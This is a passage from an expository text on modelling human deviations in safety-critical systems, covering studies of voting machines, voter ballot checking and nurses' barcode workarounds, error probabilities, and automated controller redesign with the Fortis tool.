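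A log also contains only the events that were recorded. A voting machine can record button presses, but not who enters or leaves the booth. If an official takes over an abandoned ballot, as prosecutors alleged in Kentucky, the machine's log shows a password, a selection, a vote, two steps back, another selection, another vote and a confirmation. A voter who went back to change candidate would leave exactly the same log, so no alignment could distinguish the fraud from a correction.

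### Whether voters check their ballots

Where logs are inadequate, researchers can watch people or run experiments. They have studied in unusual detail how voters check printed ballots. A voter using a ballot marking device makes choices on a screen, and the device prints a paper ballot, which the voter puts into a scanner. A hacked device could display the right choices and print different ones. An audit of the paper would not reveal this, because the paper itself would be wrong, so security depends on voters noticing the error.

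For *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues set up mock polling places in two libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan. They told 241 participants that the study was about the usability of a new machine. The ballot had 13 contests from a recent election, and the machines changed the vote in one contest on every printout. Of the 91 people who voted without special instructions or aids, 40% looked at the printout for at least two seconds, 7.8% described the error in a survey afterwards and 6.6% told a poll worker.

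Bernhard and colleagues calculated what this could mean for an election with a 1% margin and 1,000 voters at each polling place. The attacker has to overcome 10 votes per polling place. Moving a vote from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two, so five altered ballots must get through. If voters correct a share r of the altered ballots, the attacker has to alter 5/(1 − r) of them, and the number of complaints per polling place is

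5r/(1 − r)

With r = 80%, this is 20 complaints, which might prompt an investigation. With r = 20%, it is 1.25. At the 6.6% observed in the experiment, it would be about 0.35, or one complaint for every three polling places. Officials would probably attribute so few complaints to voters' own mistakes. Five participants who noticed the change thought they might have caused it themselves.

The main reply, Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore's *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question* (2020), argued that such rates combine two separate questions, whether people look and whether people who look can find an error. In their own mock election in Houston, only 25 of 108 participants examined the printout, but 19 of those 25 (76%) noticed at least one change. With printed and spoken reminders, 44% of participants looked, compared with 2% without reminders.

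The other 83 participants might not have matched the 76% rate, since people who choose to check may be more careful than those who do not. Some ballots also had changes in 40% of the contests, and noticing any one change counted as a success.

A follow-up avoided the problem of self-selection by telling everybody to check. Kortum, Byrne and colleagues (2022), in *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, asked 64 people to compare their printouts with how they had voted and mark any differences. Across 1,440 contests, the participants missed three changes and reported one that did not exist. The researchers reported this as 99.8% accuracy, but that figure includes the contests that nobody had altered. If the experimental groups were equal in size, 224 contests were altered, and people caught about 98.7% of those. This is still very good, but the conditions were favourable because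 the participants knew that finding errors was their job and had a written list of the candidates they were supposed to have chosen.

They also spent an average of 57 seconds on a ballot with five contests and almost four minutes on one with 40. Voters in real elections are much quicker. In a study commissioned by Georgia's secretary of state and obtained by the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, observers watched more than 4,000 voters in 39 precincts on Election Day 2020. Of these, 20% did not check their ballots at all, 31% looked for less than a second, 30% for one to five seconds and 19% for longer. An earlier study in a real polling place, reported in Princeton CITP's *Why voters should mark ballots by hand*, found that half the voters did not inspect their 18-contest ballots and that the others took 3.9 seconds on average. A report for the US standards institute NIST, based on detailed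 observation of 35 voters, also found no strong habit of checking.

The Georgia study used unaltered ballots, so it measured how much voters looked at their printouts, not whether they would notice an error. Together with the experiments, though, it leaves little doubt that most voters can find an error and that most do not look long enough to do so. The model should reflect both findings. A normative environment in which every voter checks the printout would be as unrealistic as one in which nobody corrects a typing error on the Therac-25.

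### How nurses use barcode scanners

Many hospitals have nurses scan a barcode on the patient's wristband and another on the medication before giving a drug. The computer compares both with the prescription and warns of a mismatch. In the designers' model, the nurse scans every time.

In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) studied five US hospitals between 2003 and 2006 by observing and interviewing staff, attending meetings and analysing the computers' records. They identified 15 types of workaround and 31 types of cause, including torn or smudged labels, failing batteries, emergencies, and wristbands that patients had chewed or soaked. In one month's records from four hospitals, nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of medications and for 4.2% of the occasions when they gave a patient medication.

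Some workarounds would not appear in those percentages. Nurses copied patients' barcodes and attached the copies to carts, doorjambs or their own belt rings, so that they could scan a patient without going to the bed. If a nurse scans the copy and then gives the drug to the wrong person, the log contains a valid scan of the right wristband and the right drug, so its fitness would be 1. Researchers could detect this workaround only by watching or asking, as Koppel and colleagues did.

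More recent studies have found even lower rates of scanning. *Barcode medication administration technology use in hospital practice* (Mulac, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2021) followed 44 nurses in Norway as they gave 884 medications to 213 patients. The nurses left 29% of the medications and 20% of the wristbands unscanned. They knew they were being observed, so they may scan less often when they are not.

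Nurses could not have scanned 196 of the 259 medications they left unscanned, because these had no barcode. Of the 688 medications that did have a barcode, nurses left out the scan for only 63, or 9%. A model of the Norwegian wards should therefore include medications without barcodes as part of normal work, rather than represent all 259 cases as nurses skipping a step.

In *Barcode medication administration system use and safety implications*, Man, Blandford and colleagues (2025) analysed 613,868 doses given on five wards of a London hospital trust. The share of medications that nurses scanned ranged from 5.6% on a busy acute ward to 67% on a urology ward. It fell over time on four of the five wards. On the fifth, where a senior nurse ran a campaign to promote scanning, it rose from under 20% to over 55%. Few nurses on the acute ward scan every medication, so a proof that assumes they do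 covers very little of what happens there.

The London study also shows why it is hard to learn people's reasons from a log. The software required nurses to choose a reason for not scanning. On four wards, the most common choice was that the barcode was unreadable, which was also the first option in the menu. Some barcodes were unreadable, but a nurse in a hurry would probably choose the first option whatever the actual reason.

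In another hospital study, *Effect of automated unit dose dispensing with barcode scanning*, observers found errors in 13.0% of scanned medications and 19.5% of unscanned ones. All five potentially harmful errors involved unscanned medications. Nurses may skip the scan more often in difficult situations, where errors are more likely anyway, so scanning did not necessarily cause the difference. Omitted drugs and wrong doses were less common among the scanned medications, but poor technique in giving the drug was not. An analyst who adds "does not scan" to a model therefore needs a property about the right drug and dose, because scanning does not ensure good technique.

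### Alerts and requests for approval

Scanning helps only if nurses respond to the warnings. In one month on four of the London wards, 37% of 586 mismatch alerts changed what the nurse did. The share was 82% for alerts about the wrong patient's wristband and 27% for alerts about discontinued or expired prescriptions.

Nurses are sometimes right to override an alert. For example, the system could raise an alert when a nurse correctly gave two 2.5 mg tablets for a prescribed dose of 5 mg. The share of overridden alerts alone therefore doesn't show whether nurses are ignoring good warnings or dismissing bad ones.

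The same difficulty arises when a person supervises an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself but asks permission for certain actions. A person who approves nearly every request may do so because nearly all of them are harmless, or because they have stopped reading them. Measuring how well the person reviews requests would require an experiment like the one in Ann Arbor, with some requests that a careful person should refuse. It would also help to measure separately, as Kortum and colleagues do, whether people read the request and whether those who read it recognise the problem. A formal model should include the transition "the person approves a harmful request" unless there is evidence that it cannot happen. A high refusal rate in such an experiment would not justify deleting the transition, but it could help an engineer decide how much to rely on approval as a safeguard.

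### Human error probabilities

To estimate how often a deviation happens, reliability analysts use a human error probability:

human error probability = number of errors / number of opportunities for error

Both numbers require judgement. In the Norwegian study, the probability of failing to scan a medication is 259/884 = 29% if every medication counts as an opportunity, and 63/688 = 9% if only those with barcodes count. The 29% is appropriate for estimating how often a drug reaches a patient unchecked, while the 9% better describes how often nurses fail to scan a medication that has a barcode.

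For most tasks nobody has counted the errors, so analysts start from a general error rate for that type of task and adjust it for working conditions such as training and time pressure. The formula from CREAM, which Bolton and colleagues used for cash machines, works this way.

Combining the probabilities requires a further assumption. Suppose a hospital has two nurses check each high-risk drug, and each misses a wrong drug once in 100 times. If their errors are independent, both miss it once in 10,000 times. But Koppel and colleagues found that the second nurse sometimes confirmed without reviewing anything. If this happens half the time, the probability that both miss the error is

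0.01 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 0.005

or one in 200, about 50 times the estimate that assumes independence.

Critics of these probabilities object that many of the general figures and adjustments rest on expert judgement, and that different analysts can reach different numbers for the same task. The conditions are also hard to measure. Wang and Pinto report that workload, one of the most studied, has no commonly accepted formal definition, and that performance can also suffer when workload is low. An adjustment that always treats less work as better would therefore be wrong for a bored operator.

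Defenders of the method can reply that a rough probability is better than none, because an analysis without one may in effect treat the error as impossible. Bolton and colleagues argue more modestly that the probabilities need only be good enough to rank designs correctly.

The London data support the critics on one point. Two of the five wards each covered neurology and neurosurgery, in the same trust, with the same software and similar numbers of medications per day. Nurses failed to scan 56% of medications on one ward and 93% on the other. The most obvious difference was the senior nurse's campaign. No single probability of "nurse omits scan" would describe both wards, and a figure from one would poorly predict the other. The ranking of two designs may still be correct if local conditions affect both equally, but that assumption needs checking.

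Error probabilities fail in a more basic way when somebody is trying to cause harm. In the voting example, if each wrong button press has a probability of 1%, the official would make all five through independent slips once in ten billion opportunities. That figure does not measure how likely the official is to make them on purpose.

An attacker also affects the error rates of honest people, by choosing when to rely on them. In the Ann Arbor experiment, 37 of the 91 voters without special instructions or aids had a change in one of the first five contests, which included the governor and US senator. Five of them (14%) reported it in the survey, compared with two of the other 54 (4%). The numbers are small, but an attacker who alters only the less prominent contests would probably face a reporting rate closer to 4% than to the average of 7.8%. Bernhard and colleagues point out that malicious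 software could also select its victims by how they vote. People who noticed the change were somewhat more likely to have filled in every contest than people who did not, although the difference was not statistically significant. The software can detect which voters have skipped contests, and could alter only their ballots.

A model with both honest and malicious people should therefore treat them differently. An analyst can give honest mistakes a probability, though an uncertain one, and leave the attacker's actions as free choices. In a Markov decision process, the model checker calculates the highest probability of harm that any attacker strategy can achieve. For the ballots, this means using the rate at which voters notice the alterations an attacker would choose, which is lower than the rate for random alterations.

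## Redesigning a controller to tolerate deviations

When a realistic deviation makes a controller unsafe, engineers can redesign the controller by hand and check it again. Zhang and colleagues did this for the Therac-25 interface in 2020, but there are many ways to change even a small machine. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues published a method that searches for a redesign automatically. They call the process robustification and their tool Fortis.

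### The repair problem

The method starts with a controller C that satisfies property P in the normative environment E but violates it in the deviated environment E_d. The task is to find a new controller C′ such that C′‖E_d ⊨ P.

P alone would allow a useless redesign, such as a voting machine that never lets anyone press *confirm*. The designer therefore adds a progress property, which here requires that *confirm* can eventually happen.

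Removing every *back* button would satisfy both properties, but a voter who selected the wrong candidate could no longer correct the mistake. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the designer list preferred behaviours, which are traces that the new design should still allow. For the voting machine, they chose ⟨select, back, select, vote, confirm⟩. The new design must satisfy every progress property, but the search may drop a preferred behaviour if this makes the redesign easier to implement. The designer ranks each preferred behaviour as Minor, Important or Essential.

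The method also requires the designer to assign a cost of Free, Cheap, Moderate or Costly to each event that the new controller has to observe or block. Observing who enters a voting booth might require an ID scanner, for example, and blocking entry might require a door that the machine controls. Counting changed transitions would be a misleading measure of cost, because deleting *back* changes little in the model but could be expensive if another company built the interface.

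The search then converts the rankings into numbers. Cheap events and Minor behaviours have priority 1, Moderate events and Important behaviours have priority 2, and Costly events and Essential behaviours have priority 3. If nₖ items have priority k, an item with priority i has the weight

W(i) = 1 + n₁W(1) + … + nᵢ₋₁W(i − 1)

The radiation machine has five Cheap events, two Important behaviours and two Essential ones, so the weights are 1, 6 and 18 respectively. One Important behaviour outweighs all five Cheap events together, and one Essential behaviour outweighs all the Cheap events and Important behaviours together (5 + 12 = 17). A redesign that keeps all four behaviours and blocks one Cheap key scores 48 for behaviour and −1 for cost.

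### Synthesising a supervisor

The method relies on supervisory control theory, which concerns a process, called the plant, that can do harm unless another component restrains it. That component, the supervisor, observes some events and can block some of them, but it cannot make an event happen. Zhang and colleagues apply the theory as follows:

1. Compose the old controller with the deviated environment. The result, C‖E_d, is the plant.
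2. Choose which events the supervisor may observe and which it may block. It must be able to observe every event that it can block.
3. Synthesise the least restrictive supervisor S that makes the plant satisfy P.
4. Combine S with the old controller. The redesign is C′ = S‖C.

The least restrictive supervisor blocks an event only when necessary to prevent a violation. Zhang and colleagues prove that it therefore keeps as many preferred behaviours as possible for a given set of events, so the search only has to choose the events.

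The press from the first section shows why observation matters. Suppose the worker sometimes starts the press with the guard open, and the supervisor can block *start* but has no sensor on the guard. Before the first start, the supervisor cannot tell whether the guard is open, so it has to block *start* and the press never runs. With a switch that detects both *open* and *close*, the supervisor can block *start* only while the guard is open, which is what an interlock does.

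### Exact and local search

A redesign that observes and blocks more events can usually keep more behaviour, but it also costs more. The search is therefore for Pareto-optimal redesigns, those where neither behaviour nor cost can be improved without worsening the other.

The basic exact search first synthesises a supervisor that may use every event on the designer's list. This is the highest-cost design, and it shows which preferred behaviours are achievable. The search then finds the lowest-cost set of events that keeps all of these behaviours. Next, it drops one behaviour, then two, and so on, looking for lower-cost designs each time. The worst-case running time is about 2^(a + b + N), where a is the number of events that have a cost, b is the number of preferred behaviours and N is the number of states in the plant.

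A faster exact search uses three shortcuts:

- If the first supervisor does not use an event, and that event costs more than all the events it does use, the search drops the event.
- The search tries removing expensive events before cheap ones.
- If a set of events is not enough, the search skips all its subsets.

These shortcuts do not change which redesigns are optimal. Local search is even faster but does not guarantee an optimal one. It tries removing one event at a time, starting with the highest-cost event, and keeps each removal if a suitable supervisor still exists. It stops when it cannot remove any more events. Suppose events a, b and c have equal costs, and either {a, b} or {c} would be enough. If local search removes c first, it ends with {a, b} and misses the lower-cost design {c}.

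### The voting machine

In the voting machine example, the deviation is a voter leaving without confirming, which lets a corrupt official change the vote. Zhang and colleagues discuss two redesigns. One removes *back*, so an official who finds an abandoned ballot can only confirm the voter's own choice. The other detects when the official enters and leaves the booth, and blocks *confirm* if the official has changed the vote. Only the second lets voters correct their selections, but it needs a way to identify who is in the booth.

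The exact search found 16 Pareto-optimal redesigns, including one that observes the official and blocks *confirm*. A redesign either keeps or gives up the only preferred behaviour, so the 16 designs have at most two different pairs of scores. The engineer needs another criterion to choose among designs with the same scores.

Each redesign is safe only for the deviation the designer supplied. Suppose a voter types the password and leaves before selecting anyone. Removing *back* does not help, because the official can select a candidate and confirm. Blocking *confirm* whenever the official is in the booth would prevent this if the scanner works. A corrupt official has reason to avoid the scanner or borrow someone else's card, but the model assumes that neither happens.

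Kang suggests two other remedies, a timeout after a period without a response and a PIN after *confirm*. Both add actions that the original machine lacks. A supervisor can only block events, so the search would not find either remedy unless somebody had already added the new action to the model.

### The radiation machine

Zhang, Dardik and colleagues (2023), in *Fortis*, describe a repair to the radiation machine that disables the Up key after the operator has chosen X-rays. This prevents the dangerous correction from X-rays to electrons, but the operator can no longer correct a wrong choice. The repair closely resembles AECL's instruction to hospitals to remove the cursor-up key.

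To exclude such repairs, Zhang and colleagues made it Essential that the operator can change the mode immediately after choosing it, and Important that the operator can still do so after pressing Enter. The exact search then found two Pareto-optimal redesigns. One blocks B until the beam setter has finished switching, much like the redesign the researchers had made by hand. The other blocks Enter instead.

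Either redesign makes the operator wait briefly after a correction, which is far less trouble than retyping the prescription. But both depend on the Set event, and the real Therac-25 had no reliable equivalent. An engineer would have to add a sensor or check that confirms the switch before either redesign could work.

The output can also be hard to read. In one run, the synthesised controller had 63 states and 130 transitions, while the original interface had only six states. Zhang's thesis proposal, *Behavioral Robustness of Software System Designs* (2024), lists displaying and explaining a synthesised repair as a research problem. This matters for safety because engineers who do not understand a repair cannot easily judge whether it suits the people who will use it.

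### The infusion pump

For the pump, Zhang and colleagues used a very broad deviation: the nurse may perform actions in any order. The pump must stop giving medicine if it loses power, and it must remain possible to complete a treatment. The preferred behaviours are completing an ordinary treatment from start to finish and resuming after a power failure.

The exact search found a single Pareto-optimal redesign. It blocks treatment while the pump is unplugged and allows it again once someone has plugged in the pump and the battery has charged.

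This satisfies the safety property but defeats much of the purpose of the battery. A patient whose pump is unplugged during a move to another ward would get no pain relief on the way. The power failure is unobservable in the model, so the supervisor cannot wait for it and has to stop the treatment earlier. Neither preferred behaviour includes running on the battery, so the search was not required to preserve it. A designer who added that behaviour might learn that the pump needs a sensor for the remaining charge, or that no supervisor can preserve the behaviour with the events available.

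### How far the search scales

Zhang and colleagues ran all three searches with a limit of ten minutes. They enlarged the voting model by adding voters and the pump model by adding a second line for medicine:

| Model | States in the plant | Basic exact search | Exact search with shortcuts | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting, 1 voter | 12 | 25.2 s | 3.7 s | 0.5 s |
| Voting, 2 voters | 25 | over 10 min | 9.2 s | 1.1 s |
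| Voting, 3 voters | 32 | over 10 min | 31.0 s | 4.7 s |
| Voting, 4 voters | 39 | over 10 min | 6 min 4 s | 28.3 s |
| Radiation machine | 21 | 1.0 s | 1.0 s | 0.6 s |
| Pump, 1 line | 104 | 1 min 4 s | 4.9 s | 1.5 s |
| Pump, 2 lines | 760 | over 10 min | over 10 min | 12.5 s |

Synthesising supervisors takes most of the time. For the voting machine with one voter, the basic search ran synthesis 2,576 times. The shortcuts reduced this to 195, and local search needed nine.

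Local search found a Pareto-optimal redesign for each of the three original machines. With two, three and four voters, its redesigns observed one, two and three more events, respectively, than the exact search's redesigns. Only local search finished for the larger pump, so nobody knows how far that redesign is from the optimum.

In later experiments, Zhang and colleagues set a 30-minute limit and added an official for every voter. The tool took 20 seconds with three voters and three officials but did not finish with four of each. It repaired a pump with three lines, whose plant had 6,248 states, in under eight minutes. Computing which deviations the same pump tolerates took 1.2 seconds, so finding a weakness can be much faster than repairing it.

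Fortis combines the two steps. It lists deviations that the controller does not tolerate, and the designer selects those that matter. Fortis then builds the deviated environment and searches for a redesign. The designer can analyse the new controller and repeat the process. The designer still needs to know the people and the workplace to choose the deviations, even if a language model suggests candidates, as in the 2026 work of Shih and colleagues.

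### Comparison with OASIS and plain control

The closest earlier method is OASIS, which Tun, Bennaceur and Nuseibeh published in 2020. It also synthesises a machine that stays secure when users depart from their expected behaviour. OASIS can change the order of the machine's actions, whereas Fortis keeps the order and lets the machine observe or block additional events.

Zhang and colleagues compared Fortis with OASIS and with plain supervisory control, which synthesises one supervisor without considering preferred behaviours or cost:

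| Model | Plain control | OASIS | Fortis, local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting, 1 voter | no redesign | loses preferred behaviour | keeps all |
| Voting, 2 to 4 voters | no redesign | no redesign | keeps all |
| Radiation machine | keeps all | keeps all | keeps all |
| Pump, 1 or 2 lines | no redesign | loses preferred behaviour | keeps all |

The comparison favours Fortis in several ways. No OASIS tool was publicly available, so Zhang and colleagues reimplemented its algorithm. The original OASIS work required only that the official not change the vote, but they required the recorded vote to be the one the voter selected. The other two methods could use only the machine's own events, while Fortis could also use events such as a person entering the booth. OASIS was also never meant to preserve a list of preferred behaviours. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and say they do not intend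 to show that Fortis is superior.

It is unclear why plain control found no redesign for the machine with one voter, since it could block *back* and the researchers present removing *back* as a valid repair. The model in the experiment may have allowed more behaviour than the simplified example.

The comparison does support a narrower conclusion, that additional sensors can allow a repair that keeps the functions users need. OASIS also produced some strange designs, including a pump that starts giving medicine after it has been turned off, but it can find designs that Fortis cannot, because Fortis never reorders actions. Zhang and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches.

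### Switching controllers at run time

All these redesigns apply permanently, even when everyone behaves as expected. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (D'Ippolito, Braberman and colleagues, 2014) instead uses a stack of controllers and switches between them as assumptions fail. Each level has its own environment model and goal. Higher levels assume more about the environment and achieve more.

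Their test case is a robot that carries products from a pickup point to a drop-off point:

| Level | Assumption about movement | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Top | every move reaches the intended place | keep transporting products |
| Middle | a move may fall short or overshoot | never pick up at the drop-off point or put down at the pickup point |
| Bottom | a move may lead anywhere | never pick up while loaded or put down while empty |

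The software compares events with all the models and uses the highest level whose model still fits. A higher controller may do only what the lower ones would allow, so its earlier decisions are consistent with the lower goals. D'Ippolito and colleagues state a theorem that the system achieves every goal up to a given level as long as the real environment fits that level's model. The software can later try to restore a higher level. For example, after losing track of its position, the robot may try to put something down to find out where it is.

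The theorem does not guarantee that the software detects a broken assumption in time. In one simulated run, the robot tried twice to move from the drop-off point towards the pickup point but never left. The top controller then commanded it to pick up a product, which the middle level forbids at the drop-off point. The software switched to the middle level only after this attempt failed. The theorem still holds, because the robot's movements did not fit the middle model either.

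The voting machine would also have trouble detecting the deviation. Unless it observes who is in the booth, the actions of an official who changes the vote still fit the model of the careful voter, so nothing triggers a switch to another controller. Changing controllers at run time therefore still requires sensors.

### Weakening the requirement

Sometimes no acceptable controller satisfies the original property, and the designer has to consider a weaker property. In *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening*, Chu, Shedden and colleagues (2023) weaken requirements temporarily, while the system is running. In one example, a drone carries a donor organ. One part of its software flies it towards the hospital, and another lands it when the battery is low. If the battery drains unexpectedly, the two requirements conflict.

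When two requirements conflict, a common solution is to give one of them fixed priority. Chu and colleagues instead let the designer limit how far each requirement may be weakened. In their simulation, the drone should normally land when its battery falls below 40%, but this threshold could drop to 20%. The delivery requirement could not be weakened. During a conflict, a solver looks for the smallest weakening that makes both requirements achievable, along with the actions that achieve them. This took 0.28 seconds on average, within the drone's 0.5-second control cycle.

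The researchers simulated 25 random scenarios for this drone and 25 for a surveillance drone that had to avoid both a boundary and a pursuing drone. On average, weakening satisfied the two requirements together better than fixed priorities did. But it did not always guarantee even the weakened requirements. The surveillance drone sometimes reached a position from which it could not avoid the boundary, and the solver then found no solution. Chu and colleagues conclude that fixed priorities may be better for critical functions such as emergency braking, where even a small loss of performance is unacceptable.

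The drones' problem is a conflict between software features, not human error, but a designer can also make a repair easier by weakening a requirement. Zhang considers a radiation machine that must prevent both overdoses and underdoses. If the designer accepts an occasional underdose, the machine no longer has to guard against a quick change from electrons to X-rays, and the redesign becomes cheaper. In March 2024 this was still a plan, with no method for weakening such properties. A later summary with the same title, *Behavioral Robustness of Software System Designs*, presents weakening as a second technique alongside supervisory control, which can produce redesigns that keep more functions or cost less.

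Weakening a property changes only which harms the proof covers and does not make the machine any safer. The engineer whose proof has failed should therefore decide whether to weaken it together with people who understand the medical consequences.

### When blocking an action causes harm

The main objection to these redesigns is that they may block an action someone needs in an emergency. People may also bypass a device that gets in their way, in which case the redesign protects nobody.

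The German workers who bypassed machine guards and the nurses who scanned copied barcodes are good evidence for the second part of the objection. But the Therac-20's protective circuits show that blocking can also work well.

The difference is plausibly due to how often a block interferes with legitimate work. The Therac-20's circuits stopped a beam that nobody wanted, whereas a guard that must stay closed during setup stops a job that somebody has to do. The formal definition of "least restrictive" in supervisory control does not account for this. A supervisor may be the least restrictive for its set of events whether it blocks one rare action or blocks an action fifty times a day.

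Preferred behaviours are the method's best protection for legitimate actions. If the designer of a press lists setup, troubleshooting and foreseen emergency actions as preferred behaviours, the search will favour redesigns that leave a safe way to do them. But the method cannot protect a legitimate action that nobody listed, as the example of the pump's battery shows.

A designer can also include the bypass in the deviated environment. Suppose the worker can bridge the guard switch so that it always signals "closed", and the supervisor has no other information about the guard. The supervisor can then never establish that the guard is closed, so it has to block every start, and the progress property fails. The synthesis result is correct: no redesign based on this switch can tolerate the bypass. The engineer needs another sensor, a switch that is harder to bridge, or a machine that gives workers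 less reason to bridge the switch.

Another possible solution is an override, like the one nurses have in the barcode system. Formally, an override weakens the requirement from "never" to "never without an override". The weaker rule may be sensible on a ward, where most people who use the override mean well, but on the voting machine the corrupt official would use it too.

How people would respond to the synthesised redesigns is still unknown. Zhang and colleagues evaluated them only on models, using preferred behaviours they had chosen themselves. A trial with nurses or voters would show whether the redesigned device fits how they work or vote, and any workarounds they found would be new deviations for the next round of analysis.
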